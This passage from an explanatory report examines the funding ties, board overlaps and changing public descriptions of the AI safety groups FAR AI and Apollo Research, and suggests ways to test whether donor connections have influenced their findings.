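Perez and Emmons now work at companies that develop leading models, so anyone evaluating those models may be judging a former colleague's work. Apollo's recusal rule covers financial interests, and its published summary doesn't mention friendships or past collaboration. Extending the rule to those ties would be hard, because in a field this small it might disqualify most of the people who know how to run the tests.

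### From existential risk to security

In 2022, FAR AI's leaders described themselves as researchers trying to reduce *existential risk*, meaning the risk of human extinction or some other permanent disaster for humanity. FAR AI now uses broader language:

| Date | FAR AI | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | A service for researchers who want to reduce existential risk from AI | An evaluation group focused on deception that could lead to catastrophe |
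| December 2023 | An incubator and accelerator for AI safety research | No new description |
| January 2026 | No new description | A company that reduces extreme risks from the most advanced AI |
| Late 2026 | "An AI security research and adoption non-profit" | A company reducing the risk of misaligned AI |

*Security* usually means protection from attackers, while *safety* in this field also covers the danger that an AI system will cause harm without an attacker. FAR AI works on both. It uses *adoption* to mean getting companies and governments to use methods that researchers have already developed. The new description suits an organisation that advises governments and tests models for developers, who may find "existential risk" too speculative. It doesn't show that FAR AI's leaders have changed their minds, and FAR AI still says it is motivated by the risks of rapid AI progress.

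Apollo Research's language has changed less. It now writes more about scheming than deception, and about securing AI systems as well as evaluating them. But it still puts misaligned AI at the top of its home page, and says that understanding scheming will make alignment solvable.

Neither organisation seems to have published a position on effective altruism. Both announced their launches on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Apollo Research has since advertised jobs there. According to the EA Forum's *Fund for Alignment Research (FAR)*, FAR AI held an online careers event in August 2022 with BERI and Epoch, where Hobbhahn then worked part-time. Recruiting through these channels doesn't establish what the founders believed.

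Gleave gave the clearest statement by a founder about effective altruism in 2021, when he was still a fund manager. He wrote that effective altruist philosophy had influenced a large fraction of people in AI safety. He was grateful for the movement's support, but thought its prominence also showed that the field had failed to reach a much larger pool of AI researchers. He hoped university laboratories would bring in some of those people. FAR AI's workshops for machine-learning researchers later had a similar aim.

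### One network or a small field?

It is easy to argue that Apollo and FAR AI belong to a single network. SFF's 2024 round alone, all of it Tallinn's money, supported both organisations and at least six others with direct ties to them:

| Recipient | Recommended | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | $639,000 | Trained Hobbhahn and Balesni; had space at FAR.Labs |
| Safe AI Forum | $580,000 | FAR AI was its host |
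| AI Futures Project | $505,000 | Kokotajlo runs it |
| FAR AI | $383,000 | — |
| Apart Research | $294,000 | Its founder is now a partner at Juniper |
| Apollo | $251,000 | — |
| METR | $204,000 | Gleave is on its board |
| Rethink Priorities | $99,000 | Was Apollo's sponsor |

These eight received about $3 million, or 16 percent of the money recommended in the round. On this view, when METR, Apollo and FAR AI agree that AI is dangerous, their opinions aren't independent, since the same few donors chose all three, partly because the donors already held that opinion. Some of the commentators are also insiders. Zvi Mowshowitz, who welcomed OpenAI's choice of outside assessors, was an SFF evaluator in 2024.

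But Mowshowitz's example also suggests that insiders don't automatically support one another. He sat on a three-person panel that recommended nothing for Apollo, $2,000 for METR and $11,000 for FAR AI.

The other explanation is that the field is small, so people keep meeting one another because they have few employers, donors and offices to choose from. Fox and colleagues say that even strong graduates of MATS and relevant PhD programmes have trouble finding AI safety jobs, because so few organisations offer them. When EA Funds announced a new fund for early AI projects, it said that this kind of work needed many more funders and evaluators.

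A simple calculation shows how many ties chance alone could produce. Suppose a field has 100 people with enough experience to sit on a board, and ten organisations each pick five of them at random. The probability that two given organisations share at least one member is

1 − (95 × 94 × 93 × 92 × 91) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.23.

If ten organisations chose their board members at random from the same 100 qualified people, about ten of the 45 possible pairs of organisations would share a member. With 1,000 qualified people, only about one pair would. A long list of shared directors is therefore weak evidence of favouritism. But chance can't explain who became qualified, since grants and training places from the same donors helped determine that.

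Funding ties matter less when outsiders can check the research. Human players have used FAR AI's attack on KataGo to beat Go programs themselves, so readers can verify that it works without knowing who paid for it. Apollo Research's tests of unreleased models are much harder to repeat. Apollo also starts every new project at its highest level of secrecy, and its researchers must justify sharing more. It has good reason to be cautious, since some results could help people misuse AI, but readers have to take more of its work on trust.

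Better records of grant decisions would help show whether personal ties affect who gets money. SFF lets its evaluators publish their own ratings, provided they protect colleagues who want to stay anonymous, so Kokotajlo could reveal how he rated FAR AI. Researchers would also need the rejected applications. If reviewers who didn't know the applicants' names rated connected and unconnected groups equally, but the connected groups still received more money, favouritism would be the likely reason.

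The best test of whether funding has influenced Apollo's findings would be for a laboratory with none of the same donors to repeat Apollo's evaluations on the same models. Comparing Anthropic with its competitors would be especially useful, because several of Apollo's backers have invested in Anthropic. If Apollo's results were consistently more favorable to Anthropic than the other laboratory's, that would be strong evidence of influence, while matching results would make the ties much less worrying.

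Even a perfect match would not show whether donors had influenced the choice of questions. Evaluators whose backers fear scheming may measure it accurately but neglect other dangers. Funders from outside the field are a useful comparison. The European Commission, for example, chose the six subjects of the contracts it offered in 2025, and only one was loss of control over AI.
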